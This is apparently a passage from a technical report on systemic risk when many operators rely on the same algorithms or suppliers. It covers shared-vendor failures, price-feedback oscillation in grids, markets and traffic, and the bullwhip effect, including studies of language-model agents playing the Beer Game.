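Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, defend monoculture against several objections. Raghavan is an author of both papers.

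| Objection to monoculture | Their view | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| It shuts some people out of every job | Reject | The number of jobs is fixed, so as many people find work as before |
| It leaves people too little control over their prospects, or makes the system too easy to game | Reject | The effects go in both directions |
| It wastes information that varied algorithms would combine | Accept in part | One algorithm that combines the varied ones can do as well or better |
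| It stops people from trying options that look worse but may be better | Accept in part | Platforms already experiment, and people differ in their preferences |

To study wasted information, Hedden and Raghavan simulated firms choosing among 1,000 candidates. Firms made the best hires when they shared an algorithm that averaged all their estimates. Separate algorithms did almost as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that building an averaging algorithm like this is always practical.

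They focus on hiring and leave fields such as medicine and criminal justice to future work. Their reply on exclusion does not carry over to most infrastructure. When one applicant misses out on a job, another gets it, but when a pumping station shuts down, nobody else receives the water. They accept that exclusion would probably rise where places are not limited, as with film awards, where every jury could choose the same actor. Power supplies that can all disconnect at once are much more like film awards than hiring.

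The combined algorithm also solves only part of the problem. It improves decisions, but it is still one service, so if it goes offline, all its users lose it at the same time.

Other results do carry over. After a substation fire, several companies may use the same software to choose among the few mobile generators for hire. This is close to Kleinberg and Raghavan's set-up. The objection about trying new options applies to water companies that all follow the same pumping advice and never find out that another schedule uses less electricity. Hedden and Raghavan rely partly on competition to limit the damage, since a firm that finds better information can hire people its rivals overlook, but a water company with no rivals has less reason to pay for a second opinion.

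### Adding the shared supplier to a simulation

The most direct method is to make the supplier its own component, with a dependency rule for each service that uses it. The forecast vendor becomes a node, and the grid operator, the water company and the warehouse chain depend on it as they depend on the substation. Vendors' own suppliers need nodes too. Thapa and colleagues include training data, model weights, software libraries, cloud providers and update channels in an AI system's supply chain. According to *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which discusses British financial firms, the infrastructure beneath the main AI models is even more concentrated than the supply of the models themselves. Two companies with different AI vendors may therefore depend on the same data centre.

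The node needs at least two ways to fail. If the service stops, the users notice and can switch to a fallback. If it sends wrong answers, every user still appears to be in full operation, so a simulation that records only whether components work will miss the problem. The modeller can represent wrong answers by splitting the error of user i into two parts:

error_i = u + e_i,

where u is the same for every user and has variance ρσ², and e_i is separate for each user and has variance (1 − ρ)σ². This reproduces the variance formula above. With the values of Ross and colleagues, u has a variance of 0.010 and e_i has 0.011.

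If users share only some suppliers, each pair needs its own correlation. *The Innovation Tax* (2026), a paper on American banks, uses

ρ_ij = ρ₀ + δ · D_i · D_j · V_ij,

where D is 1 for a bank that has adopted AI and 0 otherwise, V_ij measures how far banks i and j share vendors, and ρ₀ is the correlation they would have anyway. With ρ₀ = 0.1, δ = 0.4 and half their vendors in common, two adopters have a correlation of 0.3. A modeller would have to guess δ for infrastructure. The formula also adds nothing for two adopters with different vendors, which is hard to square with the results of Kim and colleagues.

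The beta-factor method is simpler and needs no node. Engineers use it for backup equipment in nuclear plants, where the American regulator, the NRC, has analysts group components that are likely to fail from the same cause, for example because they have the same manufacturer. The method assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures come from a shared cause that takes out the whole group. If each component fails with probability Q, the chance that two fail together is

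βQ + [(1 − β)Q]².

With Q = 1 in 1,000 and β = 0.05, the probability of joint failure is 0.00005 + 0.0000009, or about 51 in a million. That is about 50 times the 1 in a million expected if failures were independent.

The probability of joint failure depends almost entirely on β, which a modeller can estimate as the share of past outages that came from the shared supplier. If one of 20 past outages did, the estimate is 0.05, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.001 to 0.25. Joint failure could then be about 2 to 250 times as likely as it would be if failures were independent.

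The beta model assumes that either a single component fails or the whole group does, according to PTC's *Common Cause Failure Models*, the documentation for a reliability program. It therefore cannot represent partial failures, although real software outages usually hit some organisations and spare others.

### How far one supplier reached

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its software. The computers crashed and could not restart normally, which disrupted airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters on the same day. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage disrupted about a quarter of the Fortune 500 and cost them $5.4 billion.

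The CrowdStrike update hit many of the machines at the company's customers and none elsewhere, so the simulation should pick organisations rather than individual computers. Applying the 1% figure to computers at random would disable about 10 machines in an organisation with 1,000, which would barely disrupt its work. A quarter is a reasonable starting value for the share of large companies affected, but it may be too high for small water utilities, which are less likely to buy the same security software.

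A small extension of the beta-factor method can use this figure. In this extension, a shock at the supplier occurs with probability s each day and disables each user with probability q. The table compares ten services that each fail on 1 day in 1,000 from all causes combined. In both models with a shared supplier, 5% of each service's failures come from that supplier, so with q = 25%, s is 1 in 5,000.

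| Daily chance that | Independent failures | Beta-factor method | Shock with q = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two fail | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 5,200 |
| At least five fail | Practically zero | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 63,000 |
| All ten fail | Practically zero | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 5 billion |

The beta-factor method overstates the chance of a total failure and understates the chance of a moderate one. Moderate failures matter more in a region that can cope with losing one service but not two. A single outage provides almost no information about s, so the modeller should try a range of values.

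A simulation also needs to set users' recovery time separately from the supplier's. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand, one at a time. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while most of its rivals recovered much sooner. A simulation that restored every user as soon as the supplier recovered would miss most of the damage.

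A supplier's internal backups can share its faults too. On 20 October 2025, a failure at Amazon's cloud data centres in northern Virginia disrupted apps, banks and government websites for much of the day. Amazon traced it to a program that updates the internet addresses of one of its databases. Several copies of the program ran independently in case one failed, but two interfered with each other and left the database with no address. The automation could not repair the fault, so engineers repaired it by hand. A modeller who assumed the copies would fail independently would have put the risk of this failure close to zero.

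The same simulation can test remedies. After its outage, CrowdStrike said it would release such updates in stages. If a supplier sends each update to a tenth of its customers first and withdraws a bad one before sending it to the rest, q falls from 25% to 2.5%. The chance that a shock takes out at least two of the ten services falls from about 76% to between 2% and 3%. Staging works well against crashes, which are obvious within minutes. It would help much less with an updated forecasting model that is accurate on ordinary days but wrong in a heatwave, because every customer would have the update long before the first heatwave.

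## Trading, pricing and routing agents that move the signal they follow

A shared forecast does harm when it is wrong, but a live price or traffic map can cause trouble even when it is accurate, because it describes conditions before thousands of controllers reacted to it. If every car charger in a region starts when electricity is cheap, the added demand pushes the price up, and if every navigation app sends its users down the same empty road, that road becomes congested.

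The responses of trading, pricing and routing agents produce the next signal they follow, so these agents can either stabilise the system or make it oscillate. In the first wave of disconnections in Virginia, by contrast, the data centres only responded to a signal produced by a short circuit.

### How strong is too strong

Suppose the price of electricity rises by *b* dollars per MWh for every extra megawatt of demand, and all the automated load together cuts its consumption by *a* megawatts for every dollar the price rises. The controllers react to the last published price. If x(t) is the gap between demand and its balanced level at step t, then

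x(t) = −ab · x(t−1).

The product ab is the gain of the loop. With b = 0.02, a surge of 100 MW plays out like this:

| Step | a = 30 (gain 0.6) | a = 60 (gain 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +100 MW | +100 MW |
| 1 | −60 MW | −120 MW |
| 2 | +36 MW | +144 MW |
| 3 | −22 MW | −173 MW |
| 4 | +13 MW | +207 MW |

The growth stops when the equipment reaches its limits. If the fleet can move demand by at most 500 MW in either direction, it hits that limit at the ninth step and then flips between the extremes. With five-minute prices, demand then swings by 1,000 MW every five minutes, although the price never moves more than $10 from its balanced level.

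The gain *a* rises with adoption. If each home responds by half a kilowatt per dollar, 60,000 homes give a gain of 0.6 and 120,000 give 1.2. A trial with 10,000 homes has a gain of only 0.1, so the problem would not appear in it.

*Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2011) gives the general theory. In its basic model, the grid operator assumes that demand in the next interval will equal demand in the last, and sets the price at the cost of producing the last unit needed. Consumers then respond to that price. The market is certain to settle if demand is less sensitive to price than supply is at every possible price. Near the balance point, the ratio of the two sensitivities is the gain ab.

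They also simulated a day of five-minute prices in a market averaging 4 GW. In one version, price-insensitive demand ran at 70% of its usual level and price-responsive demand made up the rest. Step-to-step volatility was 2.3 times as high as without real-time pricing. In another version, with insensitive demand at 7.5% and a steeper cost curve, it was 51 times as high. The two versions differ in several ways, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of adoption. A third set of runs kept the cost curve fixed, and volatility again rose as the insensitive share fell.

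Forecasting from an average of several past intervals could steady the price near its balance point, but once the ratio exceeded about 1.05, no such average in Roozbehani and colleagues' simulations made the market settle from every starting point. The model leaves out line limits and uncertain supply, and they acknowledge that more responsive demand might be desirable when supply is volatile.

### Slowing the reaction

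One remedy is to let only some devices react at a time. Suppose a random share *k* of them reads each new price and the rest keep their last setting. Then

x(t) = [1 − k(1 + ab)] · x(t−1),

which settles if k is below 2/(1 + ab). With a gain of 1.2 and half the devices reacting, the multiplier is −0.1, so a surge of 100 MW becomes −10 MW and then 1 MW. The same rule keeps a fleet stable up to a gain of 3, or 300,000 homes in the example. Beyond that, the share has to fall further, and at a gain of 9 it must be below a fifth.

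The delays have to differ between devices, as with data centres reconnecting after a voltage dip, or the same jump in demand will happen later. Slower devices are also less useful when a power station fails and the grid needs an immediate response.

### Car chargers and home batteries

Timers synchronise demand in the simplest way. Hirth's *Smart charging without rebound peaks* (2026) collects earlier findings on electric cars. In one study, 1,000 cars that started charging when the cheap rate began drew 3,688 kW at their peak, against 871 kW under a flat price. In another, cars that sought out the lowest prices pushed a transformer to 253% of its rating at 30% adoption. Cars that started at random times still pushed it to 112%, because they still needed the energy. A third study found that staggered start times avoided overloads on a network where 34 of 56 transformers would otherwise have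 exceeded their limits.

Studies like these usually take the price as given, however many cars or batteries respond to it. Hirth (2026), in *The overlooked price feedback*, reviewed 18 simulations of home batteries and found that none let the batteries affect the wholesale price. He then ran the comparison with 100 simulated German homes behind one transformer, half with solar panels and up to half with an 8 kWh battery. He assumed 190,000 identical neighbourhoods across the country and measured the average load in the busiest 1% of hours.

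| Half of homes respond to price | Local peak, prices fixed | Local peak, prices respond |
|---|---|---|
| Home batteries | +83% | −6% |
| Electric cars | +324% | +24% |

With fixed prices, the batteries charged or discharged in perfect unison for 169 hours of the year. When prices responded, this fell to 7 hours, because charging in the cheapest hour raised that hour's price and pushed some charging into other hours.

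Hirth explains the size of the remaining peak with a geometric argument. On a winter night, national demand net of wind and solar falls to a low point and rises again, roughly in a V. Batteries fill the bottom of the V until the price, and therefore demand, is flat. If the sides slope at *r* GW per hour and the filling is *D* GW deep, it forms a triangle with a base of 2D/r hours and an area of D²/r. That area must equal the energy *E* that the batteries take in, so

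D = √(rE).

With r = 3.9 and E = 76 GWh, D is about 17 GW. One neighbourhood's share is 91 kW, which, added to 68 kW of ordinary load at that hour, makes 159 kW. This is below the old evening peak of 169 kW. If the batteries were concentrated in half as many neighbourhoods, each neighbourhood's charging load would be √2 times as large, and its total load would reach about 197 kW. Hirth's simulations also show that local clusters can still create new peaks.

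This is a strong correction to the earlier studies, but it depends on households behaving as the equilibrium requires. Suppose electricity would cost $40 at 2 am and $42 at 3 am without any batteries, and each gigawatt of charging adds $1. A 10 GW fleet reaches equilibrium with 6 GW charging at 2 am and 4 GW at 3 am, when both hours cost $46. But at equal prices no household has a reason to prefer either hour. If the software in every battery breaks ties by picking the earlier hour, all 10 GW charge at 2 am. Once retailers expect this and bid accordingly, 2 am becomes the more expensive hour and the fleet moves to 3 am.

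Hirth acknowledges this flipping and says his simulations compute the equilibrium directly and assume that households carry it out. He argues that retailers have good reason to anticipate their customers' behaviour, since they pay for any shortfall, and that differences between batteries make the response predictable. That is plausible for a mixed fleet but less so for one running a single company's software, unless that company also decides when each battery charges, as some contracts allow.

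In *An analytical model to explain under which conditions home batteries create new* (2026), also by Hirth, a tariff with cheap and expensive periods set long in advance produces the same local peak as fixed wholesale prices, even when its rates come from the equilibrium.

### Batteries that follow the balancing price

Belgian electricity companies must match what they put into the grid with what they take out, and they pay or receive an imbalance price for any difference in each quarter-hour. The grid operator, Elia, publishes a running estimate of this price every minute, and some batteries follow it. Elia also encourages companies to depart from their schedules when that helps the grid.

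*Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models* (Bruninx, Decuyper and colleagues, 2026) simulates what happens as more batteries respond to the latest price. Each battery discharges at full power when that price is above one threshold, charges at full power when it is below another, and otherwise stays idle. The batteries fall into three groups with different appetites for risk, and their thresholds come from 2022 prices. Their actions change the imbalance on the grid, the simulated operator calls on reserves to correct it, and the cost of those reserves sets the next price. The simulation uses data from 2023.

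With 200 MW of batteries, the operator's balancing costs were about 12.5% lower than with none. The savings shrank as more batteries were added, and from 450 MW the costs were higher than without any, because the fleet overshot and the operator had to pay for reserves to counteract it. The batteries still made money at that size, so no owner had a reason to stop, even though each owner's profit per megawatt had fallen.

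The quarter-hour averages hardly changed, but the minute-to-minute imbalance grew. If the imbalance alternates each minute between +100 and −100 MW, it averages less than 7 MW over fifteen minutes, but the operator still needs reserves in both directions. Companies settle on the average, so their bills don't reflect the swings.

Bruninx and colleagues tested three formulas for the imbalance price. Setting the price at the average cost of reserves, rather than at the most expensive bid, gave the lowest costs from 300 MW upward, but costs followed a similar pattern under all three formulas. They suggest requiring batteries to respond gradually or penalising those that contribute to large overshoots, but they tested neither measure. The simulation leaves out reserves shared with neighbouring countries, and its batteries never adjust to past errors. The 450 MW figure is therefore a poor guide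 to Belgium's actual limit, though the pattern of gains followed by losses is consistent with the gain model.

A national balancing price can also overload local lines, because batteries respond to it in congested and uncongested areas alike. Nguyen, Van Der Holst and colleagues (2025) propose a price that depends on local congestion in *A congestion-dependent imbalance pricing mechanism for regions allowing passive balancing*. In a simulation of part of the Dutch distribution grid, it reduced unexpected peaks in congested areas, and companies elsewhere continued to help balance the system.

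### Trading algorithms in energy markets

Trading software can also react to other companies' bids. Dutch grid operators publish a bid ladder, a list of the prices at which companies offer to raise or lower their output. The ladder currently appears while companies can still change their bids, so a program can adjust its own bids to those of its rivals. *Codewijzigingsvoorstel biedprijsladder* (2026), a proposal by the operators' association, Netbeheer Nederland, says that algorithmic trading is growing steadily. On 26 March 2026, the association asked the regulator to have each ladder published only after the bids are final, but before the quarter-hour it covers begins.

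The data company Montel Energy objected that traders use the early ladder to manage risk and set their bids. The operators replied that everyone in the Dutch market receives the price of the last bid needed, so a company can bid its own costs without studying its rivals. They also said that enforcement against manipulation takes too long to be the only protection.

The change would break the loop between one company's bids and another's, but not the loop between published prices and batteries. The operators want to keep the second loop because companies need the information to decide when to help the grid. The change also might not prevent tacit collusion of the kind that Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's simulations suggested. In Sweden, Energiforsk's *Study on publication of price information for balancing markets* (2026) considers the opposite change, publishing more information close to real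 time, and weighs greater flexibility and lower costs against the risk of overreaction.

### Forced selling in financial markets

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then recovered nearly all their losses the same day. At the low point, companies had lost more than a trillion dollars in value. Automated trading contributed to the start of the crash, the continued fall and the recovery, according to the regulators' report cited in *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (Paulin, Calinescu and Wooldridge, 2018).

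Paulin and colleagues simulated how such a crash spreads from one share to another. In their model, banks lend to investment funds that hold overlapping sets of shares. Simulated traders buy and sell each share through an order book, the list of outstanding offers. When prices fall, a fund that has borrowed too much relative to its own money has to sell, which lowers the price for every other fund that owns the same shares.

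For example, a fund might own $400 million of shares, $300 million of it bought with borrowed money, and be allowed at most four dollars of shares for every dollar of its own money. If prices fall by 1%, its shares are worth $396 million and its own money falls to $96 million. It may then hold only $384 million of shares, so it must sell $12 million. If each $10 million of sales lowers the price by 0.5%, the fund's sales cause a further fall of 0.6%, which forces more sales, and the total fall approaches 1%/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5%. If other traders have withdrawn their offers and each $10 million lowers the price by 1%, the gain rises from 0.6 to 1.2, and the fall continues until someone outside the loop buys.

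The arithmetic is similar to that of the electricity example, but the feedback has the opposite sign. Price-responsive demand counteracts a price change and may overshoot, whereas forced selling pushes a falling price down further. Random delays spread out the forced selling and give buyers time to arrive, but they don't change the gain.

The 12 earlier models that Paulin and colleagues surveyed all use a fixed formula for how far sales lower the price. In their own model, the order book determines the drop, so a sale can lower the price much more in a crisis. They found that spreading investments over more shares could either speed up or slow down contagion when funds held similar portfolios. More surprisingly, greater similarity between portfolios sometimes made the system more stable. Because there was little time to intervene once a crash had started, they favour precautions taken beforehand.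 The model has only one trading venue and no derivatives, so it leaves out other ways a crash could spread.

Recent work applies the same kind of multiplier to AI. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, define

r = φρβ/λ′,

where φ is the share of investors using AI, ρ is how similar their signals are, β is how strongly prices feed back into the values that the AI predicts, and λ′ is how far trading moves the price. Losses in extreme events grow by a factor of 1/(1 − r). From the quarterly holdings of nearly 11,000 American investment managers, they estimate that r is between 0.15 and 0.35, which would make those losses 18% to 54% larger.

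These numbers call for caution because Meng and Chen infer AI adoption partly from how similar investors' holdings have become, and holdings can converge for other reasons. Their quarterly data also can't show what happens within a day, and Meng and Chen concede that their estimate of β does not establish cause and effect. In their formula, r is zero without feedback (β = 0), however high the similarity. For example, Ross and colleagues' language-model traders acted alike, selling together after reading the same false commentary, but were not retrained on the resulting prices.

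Meng and Chen report that the Bank of England, the European Central Bank, the Financial Stability Board and the International Monetary Fund have identified AI-driven convergence as an emerging concern. Meng and Chen accept that moderate adoption can make prices more accurate, and they do not claim that AI always raises the risk.

### Drivers who follow the same map

*Using microsimulation feedback for trip adaptation for realistic traffic in Dallas* (1997) describes this loop inside a traffic simulation. A planner moved drivers to whichever route had been faster in the previous run. When two routes were similar, the faster one filled up, and the planner sent drivers back in the next run. Once the swings became obvious, the researchers discarded the latest plan and rerouted a smaller percentage of trips, which is the same remedy as a smaller *k*. Removing the swings made sense for simulating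 a typical day, but a modeller studying how live navigation affects traffic should keep them, because real apps may produce them too.

The result depends on the share of guided drivers. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 cars set off in each round and choose between two routes. An accident has slowed route 1, so it takes 16 minutes plus one minute per 100 cars, while route 2 takes 10 minutes plus one minute per 100 cars. Unguided drivers don't know about the accident and split evenly. Guided drivers all take the route that was faster in the last round.

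| Share guided | What guided drivers do | Average trip |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 18.00 min |
| 30% | Always take route 2 | 17.55 min |
| 50% | Always take route 2 | 17.75 min |
| 70% | Switch routes every round | 20.45 min |
| 100% | Switch routes every round | 23.00 min |

Guidance helps at first because it moves some drivers away from the accident. When more than 60% of drivers are guided, they make route 2 slower than route 1. The map then sends the next group the wrong way because its information, though accurate, is one round old. An app that accounted for how many drivers would follow it could send 800 cars down route 2 and 200 down route 1, and everyone would take 18 minutes.

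Researchers run the same experiment with realistic networks. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023) combines a two-route model with a detailed traffic simulator. As the share of guided drivers rises, travel time increases on one route and falls on the other, and in some cases more drivers head for the first route than it can carry. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) raises the share of guided vehicles from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps and repeats each step ten times with a different random mix of drivers. The unguided drivers follow an approximate version of the fastest route, which is more realistic than an even split. Guidance also affects these drivers because they share the road with guided vehicles, so the researchers consider their estimates conservative.

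At a larger scale, *Simulating the Impact of Dynamic Rerouting on Metropolitan-Scale Traffic Systems* (2022) simulates a day in the San Francisco Bay Area, with 19 million trips on a million road links. A run in which half the vehicles can reroute takes about three minutes, so it is practical to repeat the simulation at many levels of adoption. The effects varied by road type and area, so a regional average could hide streets where traffic gets much worse.

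Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, show mathematically that widespread use of routing apps can make drivers switch continually between highways. To prevent this, they propose limiting how quickly travellers react to congestion.

### Where the oscillation disappears

The three fields represent their agents differently, and each has a version of equilibrium that removes the delay.

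| Field | Typical agents in these models | What the equilibrium version assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Demand curves, price thresholds, households that know future prices | Retailers have already allowed for every reaction |
| Finance | Traders placing orders, funds with borrowing limits, investors with similar signals | Prices already reflect how traders respond |
| Roads | Vehicles taking the fastest route, or shares of drivers per route | No driver would gain by switching |

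An equilibrium model solves for the point where everyone's reaction fits everyone else's. In the gain model that point is x = 0 whether the gain is 0.6 or 1.2, so the solution does not show that the larger fleet, with a gain of 1.2, is unstable. It can even make that fleet look better. Suppose a power station fails and leaves the grid 220 MW short. The equilibrium gap is 220/(1 + ab), which is 137.5 MW with a gain of 0.6 and 100 MW with a gain of 1.2. But the larger fleet's gap does not settle at 100 MW. It runs 220, −44, 273, −107 and 349 MW in successive steps.

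Hirth's formula for the night-time peak also omits the slope of the price curve, which determines whether a fleet that reacts late will settle.

Modellers can check for this with little effort. They start the simulation at its equilibrium, add a small disturbance, and let every agent react to the last published signal with its real delay. If the disturbance dies out, the equilibrium is a reasonable summary. For home batteries, they would publish the equilibrium prices, let each battery's software choose its own schedule, and compare the total with the schedule the model assumed. The time step has to be shorter than the agents' reaction time, or averaging will hide the swings, as it did in the Belgian quarter-hours.

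The equilibrium assumption is most reasonable when the same agents face the same situation repeatedly, as retailers do when they bid every day and lose money on their mistakes. It is much less reasonable after a substation fire, when the traffic signals are dark, the price has jumped and nobody has yet seen how the other controllers will react.

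## Automated ordering and the bullwhip effect in supply chains

In a supply chain, a shop orders from a wholesaler, the wholesaler from a distributor and the distributor from a factory. The companies further up often know little about the market beyond the orders they receive. If the ordering software at each step makes orders a little more variable than the demand it responds to, the factory can face large swings even when customers buy almost the same amount every week.

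The bullwhip effect is the growth of order variability from retailer up to factory. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) reports that Procter & Gamble found its distributors' nappy orders varied more than consumer demand could explain. At Hewlett-Packard, resellers' printer orders varied more than customer demand, and orders to the chip-making division varied even more.

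### The Beer Game

The Beer Game is a classroom exercise from the 1960s in which four players run a beer supply chain as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Every week, each player ships what the customer below has ordered, as far as stock allows, and decides how much to order from above. The players may not talk to each other, and only the retailer knows what the public buys. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which an order takes a week to reach the supplier and the beer takes two more weeks to arrive. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and a case owed to a customer costs $1. The players try to minimize the chain's total cost.

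In the standard game, the public buys 4 cases a week for four weeks and 8 a week from then on. That one change causes large swings in most teams. John Sterman, who ran the game as an experiment in 1989, attributed the swings to players overlooking orders that had not yet arrived. Suppose a player is 8 cases short and orders 8 extra. Nothing arrives for three weeks, so the player orders 8 extra in each of the next two weeks and ends up with 24 extra cases to cover a shortage of 8.

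Ordering software usually counts stock that is on its way, so it should not make this mistake. Lee and colleagues argue that the swings would not disappear, because the players also have good reasons to vary their orders. They don't know whether a busy week is the start of a trend, so a sensible player orders more in case it is. Both explanations are probably partly right. Long and colleagues cite later experiments by Croson and Donohue in which people's orders still swung after the researchers removed the usual rational causes.

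### Four causes that need no mistakes

Lee and colleagues start from an idealised retailer whose orders vary exactly as much as its sales. Demand is steady enough that past sales don't help predict future sales, the supplier never runs out, placing an order costs nothing, and the price never changes. The retailer minimises its costs by restocking to a fixed level each period, so each order equals the previous period's sales. Dropping any one of these conditions makes orders more variable than sales, even if the retailer still minimises its costs.

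| Condition dropped | What a cost-minimising buyer does | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Past sales are no guide to the future | Raises its stock target after a good week | Share sales data, shorten delivery times |
| The supplier never runs out | Orders more than it needs, to get a larger share | Ration by past sales instead of by orders |
| Placing an order costs nothing | Collects several days' needs into one order | Make ordering cheaper, spread out order days |
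| The price never changes | Stocks up when the price is low | Keep one steady price |

During a shortage, buyers can compete for stock by ordering more than they need. Suppose three warehouses need 150 pallets each, but the supplier has only 300 and divides them in proportion to orders. If all three order 150, each gets 100. If one orders 300 instead, it gets the 150 it needs and the others get 75 each. All three therefore have a reason to order 300, but if they all do, each gets 100 again and the supplier counts 900 pallets of demand when the real need is 450.

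Batching makes a supplier's orders most variable when many buyers order on the same day. Suppose 20 shops each sell an average of 10 cases a day, with a standard deviation of 3, and order every five days. If they spread their order days evenly, the supplier's daily orders have a standard deviation of about 13 cases. This rises to about 90 if each shop's order day is random, and about 400 if all of them order on Mondays. Ordering programs with the same default schedule would all order on the same day, just as identical settings made data centres disconnect from the grid together. Lee and colleagues describe manufacturers that receive more than 70% of a month's orders in its last week because their customers' planning systems run on the same monthly cycle.

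### How much a textbook rule amplifies

Forecasting contributes to the bullwhip effect in almost every ordering program. *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain* (Chen, Drezner and colleagues, 2000) calculates how much forecasting adds to the effect under a very common rule, and their book chapter *The Bullwhip Effect* gives the derivation.

This is an order-up-to rule, like the warehouse program that tops stock up to 100 pallets, but its target changes. The target is L times the average demand over the last p periods, where L is the number of periods from placing an order until it arrives. Each order therefore replaces what customers have just taken and adjusts stock to the new target.

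When a new demand figure enters the average, the oldest one drops out. The average changes by the difference between them divided by p, and the target changes by L times as much. The order is therefore

q = (1 + L/p) · (newest demand) − (L/p) · (the demand that dropped out).

If demand in one period is independent of demand in another, the variance of the order is the variance of demand multiplied by the sum of the squared weights, (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)². Multiplied out, this gives the bound:

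Var(orders) / Var(demand) ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p².

The two sides are equal when the target is L times the average. Real programs usually add a safety stock that also changes with recent data, which can only raise the ratio in this model.

With L = 2 and p = 4, the weights are 1.5 and 0.5, and the ratio is 2.25 + 0.25 = 2.5. If each company further up the chain applies the same rule to the orders it receives, the bounds multiply, so over three stages the ratio is at least 2.5³, or about 15.6. If all three companies forecast from the retailer's sales data instead, the delays add up but the bounds don't multiply. With a total L of 6, the ratio is 1 + 12/4 + 72/16 = 8.5. Sharing the data nearly halves the variance at the third stage, but it doesn't remove the bullwhip effect.

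The same formula gives each company's response when demand in the Beer Game jumps from 4 to 8 cases:

| Weekly orders | Weeks 1–4 after the jump | Weeks 5–8 | Weeks 9–12 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 10 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Wholesaler | 13 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Distributor | 17.5 | 4 | 8.5 | 8 |
| Distributor, with the retailer's sales data | 14 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The distributor in this table orders more than twice what the public drinks and then half of what it drinks. These swings happen because each program correctly follows a sensible rule, not because of panic, forgotten beer in transit or arithmetic errors.

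The result assumes fixed delivery times, and the plain formula assumes independent demand. If demand in one period has a positive correlation ρ with demand in the last, the added terms shrink because they are multiplied by 1 − ρᵖ. The derivation also assumes that companies can return surplus stock for free. A factory using the same rule would order 24.25 cases a week and then −2.75, which means sending beer back. Chen and colleagues report that allowing free returns had little effect on the results of their simulations.

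A harder objection is that the rule is not really correct. If demand is independent from one period to the next and its average never changes, a fixed target would be better, because the moving average only responds to noise. A retailer who doesn't know that the average is constant can't rely on a fixed target, but Lee and colleagues avoid the objection entirely. In their model, the retailer knows exactly how demand behaves and minimises its costs, and demand is positively correlated from one period to the next. They prove that orders still vary more than sales. With a correlation of 0.5 and the same delivery time as above, their formula gives a ratio of about 2.3.

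More elaborate forecasts can increase the amplification. Exponential smoothing, which weights recent sales more heavily than old ones, gives a ratio of 3.4, compared with 2.5 for an equally accurate moving average. Chen and colleagues also show that a program that looks for a trend amplifies more than one that doesn't, even when there is no trend to find. Lengthening the moving-average window to p = 8 lowers the ratio to about 1.6, but the program then takes twice as long to adjust to a lasting change in demand.

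### From a learned player to four

A learned policy does not need a formula for the target. In *A Deep Q-Network for the Beer Game*, Oroojlooyjadid, Nazari and colleagues (2017) trained a single player with a version of DQN, in which a neural network estimates the long-run result of each possible order and the player picks the order with the best estimate. The other three players followed fixed formulas. When those formulas were order-up-to rules with well-chosen targets, the learned player's orders were close to the best possible. When they imitated typical human ordering, the learned player did significantly better than an order-up-to rule in the same position.

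Choosing the reward was difficult because only the retailer pays for shortages in many versions of the game. An upstream player trained only on its own costs will learn to order nothing, since it pays only for holding stock. Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues therefore trained their player on the total cost of the chain. They tested only one learned player at a time and left teams of learned players to later work.

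Long and colleagues had language-model agents play all four roles. Each agent received a short description of its role, costs, stock and latest orders, and replied with the number of cases to order. They compared the results with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played the same game in teams. The table shows the average total cost of a 20-week game in dollars.

| Players | No help | Budget limit | Customer demand shared | Both |
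|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 4,351 | 4,383 | – |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,608 | 1,765 | 1,596 |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 2,080 | 1,235 | 1,559 | 1,063 |
| Small Qwen model | 728 | 708 | 678 | 652 |
| Student teams | 3,207 | – | – | – |

The best result, a cost of $652, is 80% below the students' average. The paper attributes it to Qwen-3 4B in the text but to Qwen2.5 3B in the results table. The choice of model mattered most. GPT-4o mini's costs were more than twice the students', and Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 broke the basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases.

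More information did not always help the agents. Giving them the current week's customer demand lowered costs for every model in the table, by between 7% and 38%. A five-week demand history with an analysis of volatility cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 69%, but the more capable models did worse with it than with current demand alone. Information about stock and orders in transit, which usually helps people, brought little benefit and often made the bullwhip effect worse.

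Long and colleagues also tried telling the agents to minimise a weighted average of backlog and holding costs, rather than just "total costs". The new wording lowered Llama 4 Maverick's costs by 15% but raised GPT-5 mini's by 22% and the Qwen model's by 70%. These figures contradict their claim that the effect on advanced models is negligible. Editing one sentence of a prompt may change a company's orders as much as replacing the model.

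### Differences between identical runs

Run-to-run variation in language-model agents can be expensive in a supply chain. In 30 runs of a 25-week game with identical demand and prompts, GPT-5 mini's total cost averaged $3,927 but reached $8,644 in the worst run.

Long and colleagues call the pattern behind this "agent bullwhip". The ordinary bullwhip effect concerns how much orders vary over the weeks of one run, while agent bullwhip concerns how much the same agent's order in the same week varies across runs. It occurs when the variance across runs grows from one position to the next up the chain, or from one week to the next. A factory that alternates between 0 and 16 cases in exactly the same way in every run shows a strong bullwhip effect but no agent bullwhip.

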